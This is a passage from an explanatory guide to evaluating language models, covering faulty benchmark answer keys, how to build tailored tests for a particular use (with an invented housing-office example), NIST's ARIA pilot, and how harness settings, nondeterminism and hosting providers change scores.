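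One faulty question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the target accepts the draft's proposals when both are the same model. The answer key gave "less than 100% of the time", because of small rounding differences in the hardware, but in theory the answer is exactly 100%.

The 1,143 repairs include questions whose only fault was in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The right-hand columns below cover only repairs that changed the question or the answer.

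| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
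| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The overall ranking stayed the same, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max were no longer tied, but the gaps between models changed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9, and on the repaired questions GPT-5.2 went from third place to first. The overall result fits the evidence from ImageNet that rankings tend to change less than scores.

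For most models, the gain on the full set is about a quarter of the gain on the repaired questions, which implies that roughly a quarter of HLE had a faulty question or answer. Models helped find and repair the errors, so the new answer keys may favour answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions. The researchers also have a possible conflict of interest because they work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than competing models.

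#### HLE-Diamond and current scores

According to Scale AI, HLE's makers removed questions that were easy to find by web search and replaced some of them from a backup pool. They later released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, made with input from research communities.

When HLE came out, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, scored 55.5% when Artificial Analysis tested it on the 2,158 text-only questions from the full HLE.

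These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the three Claude models. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing its two sets of HLE scores because it runs HLE-Diamond without tools and 272 of the HLE-Diamond questions include an image.

Scores on the original HLE may also be near their ceiling. If a quarter of its questions are faulty, and a perfect model matched the old answer keys on a fifth of those (about the best rate in the table), it would score around 80%. By this rough estimate, gains much beyond 74.2% could be hard to interpret.

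### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, has a similar history. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random subsample found that about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the set.

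The earlier reviewers most likely missed so much because they lacked time. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so probably few reviewers reworked one from scratch. Before the corrections, fatal errors in a third of the problems might have limited even a perfect model to about 67%. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models had reached 94% by September.

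### Finding the faulty items

In double annotation, two people answer each item independently, without seeing the answer key, and a third settles any disagreement. This catches slips and many ambiguous questions, but it misses errors that both people make, such as applying a rule that has changed since they learned it.

Expert review can catch those, provided the expert works out the answer before looking at the key. A reviewer who reads the official solution first is more likely to find it plausible. Even qualified reviewers need enough time to do this work, as HLE and FrontierMath both show.

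Evaluators can also look for items that strong models fail and weak ones pass. For each item, they compare how the models that passed and the models that failed scored on the rest of the test. If the passing models did worse, the answer key may contain a common mistake. The method takes little work, but it needs results from many models and gives false alarms. It also misses a wrong key when every model answers correctly, because all of them are marked wrong and the item looks hard. HLE's filter let through items of this kind.

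A model's confidence can also help reviewers find faulty items. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between confidence and errors in the question or key, so reviewers short of time could start with the items where a strong model's confident answer is marked wrong.

Bean and colleagues include several of these precautions in a checklist for benchmark makers:

- Sample items so that they represent the whole range of tasks.
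- Verify every item, especially in large or automatically generated sets.
- Include variations that models are known to be sensitive to, such as rewordings.
- If items come from an older benchmark, name it and report its strengths and faults.
- Compare results on the old and new versions, and explain the changes.

A benchmark could meet all five points and still have many wrong answers in its key. Its makers should also have experts answer a random sample of items without seeing the key, then publish the estimated error rate and how long the experts spent on each item.

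In the invented example, two housing officers could each answer the 400 questions separately, with a lawyer settling their disagreements. The lawyer should also check some of the answers they agree on, in case both officers rely on an outdated rule. Comparing strong and weak models won't work with only Model A and Model B, but staff can recheck the key wherever both models give the same "wrong" answer. They should also recheck some answers marked correct, because if they look only at apparent failures, every correction will raise a score and they will miss items where a model got credit for matching a bad key.

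## Tailoring an evaluation to a particular use

A correct answer key makes a score accurate for the questions in the test, but a buyer's own questions may be quite different. General benchmarks rarely match a buyer's users, documents and software, so buyers who need results that apply to their own use usually have to build at least part of a test themselves.

### Why a general score can mislead a buyer

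Tenants' letters are messier than most benchmark questions, and users also write in different languages. In late 2024, experts from nine Asian countries tested language models in their own languages for stereotypes common in each country. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, helped run the exercise, and its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) reports that cultural bias was not uncommon in everyday use, even when testers weren't trying to provoke it. Gender bias was the most common kind, largely in situations involving caregiving. A bias benchmark written in English for American users could easily miss these biases.

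Much of what a buyer relies on is also outside the model. The housing office's assistant has to find the city's rules in a set of documents before applying them, and a general benchmark tests neither the documents nor the search. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) observes that connecting a model to existing data and systems creates more places where something can fail, yet most testing work focuses on the models themselves. The foundation, which IMDA set up, matched 17 organisations that use generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. IMDA then drew on their experience for the Starter Kit.

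Finally, most benchmarks count every mistake equally. If one kind of mistake could make a buyer lose a lawsuit and another would hardly matter, the buyer needs to know which kind a model makes.

### Starting from the harms

IMDA wrote the Starter Kit for organisations that build applications on language models and want to test them before release. It is voluntary and covers five risks: wrong or invented answers, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts designed to override an application's safeguards. Organisations using it first choose the relevant risks and set pass marks, then run the tests and analyse the results.

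Few organisations can test everything thoroughly, so IMDA recommends listing the ways people will use the application and asking what could go wrong in each. A medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories might omit a condition. One that advises how urgently patients need care might also recommend less care for some groups than for others.

In this exercise, CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, ranked wrong figures as its main risk because the whole product depends on accurate ones. It also identified the risk that someone might prompt the system into reporting zero emissions, which a general benchmark would be unlikely to include.

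In the invented example, the housing office's list might include a tenant who misses a deadline, a tenant who withholds rent on bad advice, and a reply that reveals another tenant's details. Needless referrals to staff belong on the list too, because they use up the time the assistant is supposed to save.

### Collecting real cases and generating others

Real cases can come from letters, call logs and complaints. IMDA recommends including both the questions users commonly ask and those where a mistake would be serious, even if they are rare.

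An organisation can also generate questions and expected answers from its own documents, by hand or with tools such as RAGAS and KnowOrNot. This takes little work, and staff can repeat it whenever the documents change. But a question written from a document tends to use the document's vocabulary, and its answer is always in the document. A tenant writes "my landlord wants me out" rather than "notice of termination", and may ask about something the rules don't cover. Generated questions help ensure that the test includes every rule at least once, but they are a poor guide to how well the assistant handles real letters.

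The test also needs questions that the application should decline. In IMDA's example, a retailer's chatbot should explain how to get a refund for a television but should not discuss whether parents are responsible for their children's crimes.

### Reading and grouping the failures

Before building the full test, evaluators can run a small trial and read every poor answer. Suppose the housing office tries an early version of the assistant on 30 letters that are not among the 80 in its test, and 12 of the replies are poor. For each poor reply, an officer writes down the first thing that went wrong, since later mistakes often follow from it. The officer then groups the notes and finds that five replies omit a deadline, four apply another city's rule, and three answer only the first of the tenant's two questions. The office can now add that last problem, which nobody may have anticipated, to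 the scoring criteria.

The groups also help staff find the cause of an error. When the assistant applies another city's rule, either the search failed to find the right one or the model ignored it. Staff can paste the correct rule into the prompt and try again. If the reply is now right, the search probably failed to find the rule.

IMDA calls this kind of check component testing and recommends it even when the replies look good, because an application can answer correctly after retrieving irrelevant documents. For the housing office, such an answer would probably come from the model's general knowledge and could be wrong once the city changed its rules.

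A very bad score can also come from a faulty AI judge, which staff would notice only by reading the replies.

### Criteria, sample sizes and pass marks

People who know the work should help write the criteria. For long answers, IMDA suggests splitting each reply into separate claims and checking them one at a time. In its example, a reply about returning headphones contains five claims, including that the customer has 14 days to return them and has to pay for shipping. Evaluators can then calculate two scores:

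- **Precision** is the number of correct claims in the reply divided by all the claims in the reply.
- **Completeness** is the number of correct claims in the reply divided by the number of claims in the expected answer.

A reply that gives four of five expected claims and nothing else has a precision of 100% and a completeness of 80%. IMDA suggests that a question-answering application might put precision first, since users can ask a follow-up question. Putting precision first would be a bad choice for the housing office, because a tenant who doesn't know about a deadline won't ask about it.

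IMDA recommends using at least 30–50 prompts to test a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. Samples of this size reveal common problems but can miss rare ones. If an application fails on 2% of prompts, a test with 50 prompts has a 36% chance of finding no failures.

If failures are independent, detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. IMDA's estimate of roughly 10,000 is far too low, because that many prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing a failure. A housing office won't write 92,000 questions, so it has to look for rare, serious failures deliberately, by choosing hard cases and having people try to make the system fail.

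There is no universal pass mark. IMDA recommends that each organisation set its own before testing, so that nobody can move it to suit the results. The organisation may adjust it afterwards, but only with documented evidence. If no number is obvious, the organisation can compare the application with the people who did the job before, with competing products, with the underlying model or with an earlier version.

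Some failures need what IMDA calls a hard gate, meaning that even one is too many. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines a hard gate with a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. One harmful piece of specialised advice triggers an investigation whatever the overall score. The hard gate matters a lot because an application that ran all 1,600 Litmus prompts could give 80 unsafe responses and still reach 95%.

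### Weighing errors at the housing office

The office defines both a wrong eviction deadline and a needless referral to staff as wrong answers. A wrong deadline could lead to a tenant losing their home, while a needless referral takes up a few minutes of an officer's time. A clumsy sentence matters less than either, so it affects only the separate mark for tone.

Suppose one assistant makes 30 needless referrals and gets one eviction deadline wrong, while another makes 10 needless referrals and gets three deadlines wrong. A simple count favours the second, with 13 errors against 31. If a wrong deadline counts as much as 20 needless referrals, the first is better, with 50 points against 70. The two are level when a deadline counts as much as 10 referrals. The officers therefore don't have to agree on an exact weight, only on whether a wrong deadline is more than ten times as bad as a needless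 referral. (With so few wrong deadlines, another sample of letters could also reverse the order.)

If the office includes 20 eviction letters among its 80, it also needs weights to correct for sampling, which are separate from these weights for harm.

The officers may decide that no number of saved referrals justifies a wrong eviction deadline. They would then want a hard gate, which rejects any assistant that gets such a deadline wrong. But 20 letters can't show that an assistant is safe, because one that gets the deadline wrong in 5% of eviction letters would still have a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. An officer should therefore check every reply about an eviction, however well the assistant scores.

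Letters also need a person if they mention violence or self-harm, depend on an officer's discretion, or involve a rule the city has just changed. The sample should contain some of each, so the office can test whether the assistant passes them on to a person. Not all letters that need a person will be obvious. For example, a tenant facing eviction may write mainly about rent.

Human review also has limits. IMDA warns that people who check large numbers of outputs get tired or start to trust the system too much. Before any replies go out, the office could slip a few with known errors into the officers' queue and count how many the officers catch.

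### Keeping the test private and up to date

The office should not show its 80 letters to either vendor, because a vendor who has seen them can adjust its product to fit them. It also needs to remove tenants' personal details from the letters and check the contracts, since running the test may send them to the vendors' computers.

If the assistant does much worse on new letters than it did in the test, staff should read the failures and add similar cases to the test. IMDA recommends testing again at regular intervals, when user feedback reveals something the test missed, and after any significant change to the model, its instructions or the connected systems. The housing office also needs to correct the answer key when the law changes. Staff should keep some questions the same from one round to the next so they can tell whether the assistant has changed or the test has become harder.

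### Scripted prompts, attackers and ordinary users

NIST has tried combining several kinds of test in a programme called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application performed one or more of three tasks, which were harmless substitutes for more serious risks. Discussing a television series without revealing the plot stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. Planning meals around a person's diet stood in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. Planning a trip stood in for the risk of confident false statements.

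The pilot tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, NIST sent them three fixed prompts about television, eight about meals and five about travel. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol in the online qualifying round. In field testing, people used the applications to plan a meal or a trip of their own, or to ask about a television series, and then filled in a questionnaire.

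An application broke its rules if it gave out forbidden content or withheld permitted content, so it could not pass by refusing everything. Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations and often found it hard to decide whether an application had broken a rule. In one set of judgements, they found 185 violations and could not tell in another 111 cases.

NIST combined the evidence using a measurement tree, as described in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025). The data sit at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below. The evaluators choose how to summarise, and their choice can change the result. In one of the paper's examples, one branch holds the values 1 and 3 and another holds 2 and 2. Averaging gives both branches a score of 2, but taking the maximum gives the first branch 3 and the second 2.

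The full report, NIST AI 700-2 (2025), gives example scores for three applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher means more risk. The applications did different tasks, so the scores can't be compared between rows.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
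| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Application A looked best with fixed prompts, and application C looked worst with them. Scoring explains part of the difference, since NIST used some questions for only one or two kinds of test. But the pattern for C also appears on a single risk question that annotators answered for all three kinds, where C scored 9.00 in model testing, 3.15 in red teaming and 1.88 in field testing.

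The prompts probably explain some of this. One of the eight meal prompts was a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", and another was a request for the same food for someone with coeliac disease. The travel prompts were mostly ordinary questions, such as how to get to Baltimore by public transport. A buyer who saw only the fixed-prompt results might therefore worry too much about C and too little about A.

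In each row, the overall score equals the highest of the three others. This is cautious because good results in one kind of test can't offset bad results in another. Averaging the three would have given C about 4.2 instead of 6.3. The office could run the same three kinds of test, using its letters, some deliberate attempts to mislead the assistant, and a supervised trial with tenants. It would do better to report the three results separately, since a single number wouldn't show which test went badly.

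The pilot provides better evidence that the three methods can disagree than it does about the applications themselves. The scores have no uncertainty estimates, and Greenberg and colleagues say that measurement trees are for now better suited to describing systems than to comparing them. NIST also waited until after testing to decide which annotation and survey questions to use for each construct, though it may do this at the design stage in future. The field testers followed instructions that began with "Suppose you want", and someone trying out a meal planner for a study may check a recipe less carefully than someone about to cook it for a child with an allergy.

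### What a tailored test costs

The main drawback of a tailored test is that its results are hard to compare with those of other tests. If an assistant scores 88% on one city's letters and a different product scores 91% on another city's, nobody can tell from those scores which product is better. The first city may not know whether 88% is good. It could find out by giving a sample of the questions, under the same conditions, to housing officers who did not write the answer key. It could also run a public benchmark alongside its own test, mainly to check whether a model behaves very differently from its published results.

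Several cities could share some of their questions and keep the rest private. IMDA is developing shared benchmarks for common needs, such as knowledge of Singapore's law, and hopes that standard tests will eventually allow rankings of applications as well as models. Such rankings would help buyers, but they would also give vendors a reason to optimise for the shared tests. A test can't be fully comparable and fully tailored at once, so a buyer choosing between two products for one office should prioritise relevance over comparability.

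The people who design the test also often want the product to pass. A team that has worked on an assistant for a year may choose the letters, settle the disputed answers and set the pass mark. Even if each of those decisions is reasonable, the result could still be too favourable.

Outside testers can help. Singapore Airlines had the testing firm Resaro evaluate an assistant that searches its documents, and IMDA reports that the method combined several metrics with expert review. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* argues that outside testing finds blind spots and builds trust, although Resaro has a commercial interest in that claim. A cheaper option for the housing office is to let a tenants' advice charity choose the eviction letters and rule on disputed answers.

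### Frameworks and checklists

NIST has also drafted a general method for designing tailored evaluations, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST released the initial public draft on August 7, 2026, and accepted comments until October 6. An organisation uses the framework to design its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon. Events and Tools test the system and produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The draft includes an example TEVV-Athlon.

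Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, sets out the four stages, which could apply to the housing office as follows:

| Stage | What the housing office might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | Decide that it needs to choose between two models and to know which replies an officer must check |
| Define and construct | Define a correct answer, choose the letters and plan the supervised trial |
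| Apply and measure | Run the letters and the trial, and score the replies |
| Synthesize and interrogate | Work out what the results support and what the test left out |

The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, who advises companies on risk and compliance, sees this as its strength. He has watched organisations get very good at proving they completed an assessment without establishing that they assessed the right risk. He expects similar pressure on TEVV-Athlon, because auditors want evidence and executives want simple results. According to Marks, the draft warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target.

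Marks argues from experience and offers no data on how organisations use the framework, which was two weeks old when he wrote. He also says little about a drawback of flexibility, which is that an organisation designing its own assessment can make it easy. A fixed minimum makes that harder. In this respect the Starter Kit is more useful to a beginner, because it specifies risks, sample sizes and when to retest. A short checklist can stop people from skipping a step, but completing it does not prove that the system works.

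The same caution applies to compliance records. A signed form may prove that someone ran a test on a certain date, but it often omits the questions, the failures and the exact version of the system. Even a longer account can leave out the result. The Starter Kit's account of how the firm Prism Eval attacked Changi Airport's customer service chatbot is a good guide to method. It names the six categories of bad behaviour the firm tried to produce, but it gives no failure rate, so a reader can't tell how safe the chatbot is.

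Before relying on results, Marks would ask what the testers wanted to learn, why they chose those measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they did not test. If a vendor reports to the housing office that its assistant passed, staff should ask for those answers, a sample of the questions, and all the serious failures. If the questions covered another city's rules, staff would learn very little about how the assistant handles their own tenants' letters, even if the questions were complete and well written and the vendor had followed every step of a framework.

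## Running a test so that others can reproduce the result

Two teams can give the same questions to the same model and get very different scores, because the harness applies many settings that people rarely publish with the score. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these settings by running ten language models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. They first followed each benchmark's own procedure, as far as they could reconstruct it, and then a standard one. Where possible, they also changed one setting at a time. Changing a single setting could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

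### One item's path through the harness

In the invented example, a tenant sends the housing office an eviction notice and asks how long they have to object. The right answer is 14 days. The harness first puts the notice and the question into a prompt template, which adds instructions and the required answer format. The template for CyberMetric, one of the audited benchmarks, showed the format with the placeholder "ANSWER: X". Four of the ten models mishandled it. One copied the placeholder, one continued the instructions, and two mostly returned nothing. Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model, scored 1.0%, while the median for unaffected models was 91.9%. All four gave valid answers once the researchers removed the placeholder.

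The harness then sends the prompt to one version of a model at one provider. Some model names, such as "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", can refer to a different version a month later, while a dated name should keep referring to the same one.

The request also includes settings for generating the answer, such as temperature. A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it chooses more randomly. CyberMetric's paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but its released script omits the setting and effectively runs at zero. Primus-Merged, a cybersecurity model, scored 17.2% with the script's settings and 57.2% with the paper's, largely because it followed the answer format more often with the paper's settings.

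Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. More effort usually helps but costs more, and long reasoning can exceed output limits. RedSage-Bench's harness stops a model at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes its reasoning first, so it never reached an answer and scored 0%. It scored 85.9% when the researchers removed the stop and allowed enough output for it to finish. SecEval's harness limits output to five tokens, but GPT-5.4's host rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3%, because the scoring software matched letters in the error messages to the correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

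Next, the harness extracts the answer. If it searches for "14", it will miss the answer "two weeks". RedSage-Bench includes three extraction rules but doesn't specify which one determines the score. On the same outputs, Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole response had to match the answer key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

Finally, the harness scores the answers and calculates a percentage, which depends on how it treats answers it can't read. On one CTI-Bench task, it could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were right. The benchmark's own scoring ignores unreadable answers, so Gemma-4 got 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. Neither number is a good measure of Gemma-4's ability, since it scored 70.9% under the standard procedure.

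### How far the rankings moved

These are extreme cases, and a careful evaluator would investigate a score of 0% before publishing it. Typical effects were smaller. For example, the median difference was 1.3 points for the eight models affected by the choice of extraction rule.

The rankings still changed a lot. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. The tenth, GPT-5.4, did not, but only because the rank comparison evidently uses its repaired score on SecEval. With its unrepaired score of 0.3%, it would have risen from last place to first.

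Berriche and colleagues also found that the Spearman correlation between the original and standardised rankings was between 0.42 and 0.73 on six benchmarks, 0.03 on SecEval and −0.47 on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions. On MMLU-CS, the specialised model Primus-Nemotron fell from first place with 87% to eighth with 76%, while the general-purpose Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70% to 90%. Someone choosing a model from the original scores could have picked a specialist that does worse in its own field than a general-purpose model.

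The particular mix of questions doesn't explain these shifts. When the researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times, every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. But they didn't repeat the model runs, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between runs.

The audit is strong evidence that rankings depend on the procedure, but weaker evidence about which ranking is right, because the standard procedure isn't the only reasonable one either. It uses an AI judge to read the answers, although on five of the eight benchmarks, changing how models generated their answers reordered the ranking more than changing how those answers were extracted. It also scores what a model writes, while some evaluators score multiple-choice questions by the probability a model gives to each option. On RedSage-Bench, scoring by probability instead raised Gemma-4's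 score from 45.7% to 86.6% and lowered Qwen3.6's from 85.9% to 59.2%.

Anyone trying to repeat the original results would also have to guess much of the procedure. The researchers looked for nine settings in the documentation of each of the eight benchmarks, or 72 in all. The documentation omitted 36, and another eight conflicted with the released materials or were missing from them, so a reader could not reproduce 61% of the settings from the documentation alone. This figure measures missing instructions, not failed attempts to repeat a result. But none of the benchmarks documented its stop sequence, the setting that reduced Qwen3.6's score to 0%.

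### A comparison with HELM

Desai and colleagues had similar trouble when they checked their results against HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The two studies shared 14 benchmarks and three models. Their model rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 on ten of the benchmarks, but only 0.25 on the four that Desai and colleagues dropped for answer-format problems.

HELM ran models at a temperature of zero and gave them worked examples that showed how to answer. Desai and colleagues gave no examples and used a temperature of 1. On those four benchmarks, the harness scores free text by exact match, so the form of an answer matters. Several also kept HELM's limit of 25 tokens, which is enough for a model that has seen examples and answers directly, but not for one that starts with an explanation. On one of these, Dyck, Llama-2-70B produced nothing the harness could score.

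Another of the four, bAbI, instructed models to answer in a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 items asked for a two-step route, such as "west north", so a model that followed the instructions could not answer them correctly. Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52 items.

The correlations are rough because, with only three models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. Desai and colleagues also chose the four benchmarks because their model rankings differed from HELM's, which partly accounts for the low average. The failed outputs are better evidence, since they show how correct answers lost credit.

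Some of the other differences arose because HELM tested the basic versions of Llama 2, while Desai and colleagues tested the versions trained for chat. On the EntityMatching benchmark, the smaller Llama 2 model scored 85.1% in HELM's evaluation and 17.6% in theirs.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

A model that always picks the most likely token should give the same answer every time. Hosted models often don't, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

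According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order of addition changes mainly because of other users' requests. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. The software splits up its sums differently depending on batch size, which slightly changes the probabilities. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

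The lab gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This software is slower. In a separate test, an improved version of it took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version.

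Different wording doesn't necessarily change a score. To see when it does, Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, 2025). One reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam had a standard deviation of 9.15 points with BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, its accuracy didn't vary.

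The exam has only 30 questions, so nine points is fewer than three questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. The two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than two points even on AIME. This fits *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which reports that shorter answers are less affected because they contain fewer tokens that could change. It also reports that rounding affects outputs at temperatures above zero, so raising the temperature does not avoid the problem.

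Yuan and colleagues recommend either averaging several runs at a temperature above zero or doing a single run at temperature zero in the FP32 number format. Customers of a hosted model can rarely choose its number format, so averaging several runs is the practical option for them.

### The same model from different providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), any company can host the model. To save money, hosts may quantise the model, which means storing its weights less precisely. Hosts may also add instructions or change the model's reasoning settings.

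In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) checked whether providers serve the models they advertise. The audit covered 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a site that passes requests to many providers. Each endpoint is one provider's service for one model. Models differ in their habitual answers to requests such as "Name a sound", so Parikh could compare every endpoint with profiles of 94 models by asking 96 questions with one-word answers, four times each. The audit cost $7.20 in total.

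Ninety-two endpoints matched the model they claimed to serve. One that claimed to serve Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4, another matched its claimed model with reasoning turned off, and two remain unexplained. Substitution therefore seems rare, but subtler differences are common. Twenty-two endpoints, including those four, answered differently from other providers of the same model. Reasoning settings were one cause. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on at least 99% of calls at 11 of its 15 endpoints, on 38% at one and on none at three.

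One-word answers can't show whether these differences affect accuracy. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B and found accuracies between 41.5% and 51.0% on the 2025 AIME exam. Endpoints that used a less precise 8-bit format averaged nine points below the 16-bit ones. This is weaker evidence, since the exam is short and the paper elsewhere gives the gap between the best and worst endpoints as 12.5 points, not 9.5. The effect of precision can also be hard to predict. *HindsightBench* (2026) found that one effect in a model's behaviour was about the same in 8-bit and 4-bit formats but unstable in the more precise BF16. Evaluators should therefore record the format.

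*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that providers may also accept different lengths of input. A long letter and the city's housing rules might together fit within one provider's limit but not another's.

Test results can differ even between one developer's own products. Evaluators usually reach models through an API, a connection for software, while most people use a chatbot. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions through both routes to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Over nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average through the API, and repeated answers agreed slightly more often. Changing the API's system prompt, temperature and reasoning settings did not reliably remove the gap. The researchers couldn't confirm that both routes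 reached exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from different versions. A buyer can't confirm this either, so the housing office should test its assistant through the same provider and connection that tenants will use.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends running a few items before the full run and checking that the results roughly match published scores. A large difference may mean that the provider is serving a degraded version of the model or that the harness is faulty.

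### Identical prompts or the best prompt for each model

Evaluators should score every model's answers by the same criteria, but they don't always need to use the same prompt. Identical prompts suit a test of ordinary use but may not test ability fairly. For example, all ten models in the cybersecurity audit got the same CyberMetric template, which caused four of them to fail.

If evaluators instead look for the best prompt for each model, the result depends partly on how thoroughly they search. On an AthenaBench task, Berriche and colleagues compared a plain prompt, one with worked examples and one that told the model to reason step by step. The choice of prompt changed a model's score by up to 40 points, with a median change of 7. If evaluators try all three prompts on one model and only the plain one on its competitor, the first model can score higher even if it is no more capable.

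The housing office will write instructions for whichever model it buys, so it should look for the best prompt for each. It should try the same number of prompts on Model A and Model B, give both the same city rules, and keep a list of the prompts it rejected.

### Keeping tuning separate from the final test

Trying many prompts on the questions used for the final score, then reporting the best result, inflates that score. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tries them all on the same 100 questions. Some will score above 80% by luck and some below. If the luck is independent from prompt to prompt, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average, but that prompt will average only 80% on new questions. An equally accurate competing model tested with only one prompt would average 80%, so it would wrongly appear seven points worse.

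With 400 questions, the best prompt would score a little under 84%, so a larger test reduces but doesn't remove the inflation. In practice the inflation is usually smaller than this, because the model tends to get the same questions wrong whichever prompt is used.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends splitting the items into three separate sets:

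- **Exploratory set:** about 2–5 items, for trying things out by hand and reading the outputs.
- **Tuning set:** typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings.
- **Evaluation set:** typically 20–30%, which evaluators don't look at until tuning is finished.

The network adds that these percentages are only a rule of thumb. The absolute number of items available for exploration and tuning is usually what matters, so a very large collection doesn't need 70–80% of its items for tuning.

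The housing office should keep all 80 of its letters for the final test and use the 30 other letters from its early trial for exploration and tuning. If it followed the percentages and kept only 20–30% of the 80 for the final test, it would have 16–24 letters, too few to cover the different kinds of eviction case. If 30 letters are too few for exploration and tuning, it can take more from its files. It should also split by letter rather than by question, because a prompt tuned on three questions about a letter could have an unfair advantage on the other two.

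### What to record

A run record should let someone else repeat the test and work out why their result differs. For the housing office, it would include:

| Record | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Questions, answer key and their version | Staff may correct the key or add letters later |
| Code commit (the identifier of an exact saved version of the harness) | A small change in the code can change the score |
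| Model version, provider, number format if known, and date | The same name can refer to different models or services |
| Full prompts, including the city rules supplied | A paraphrase is not enough to repeat a run |
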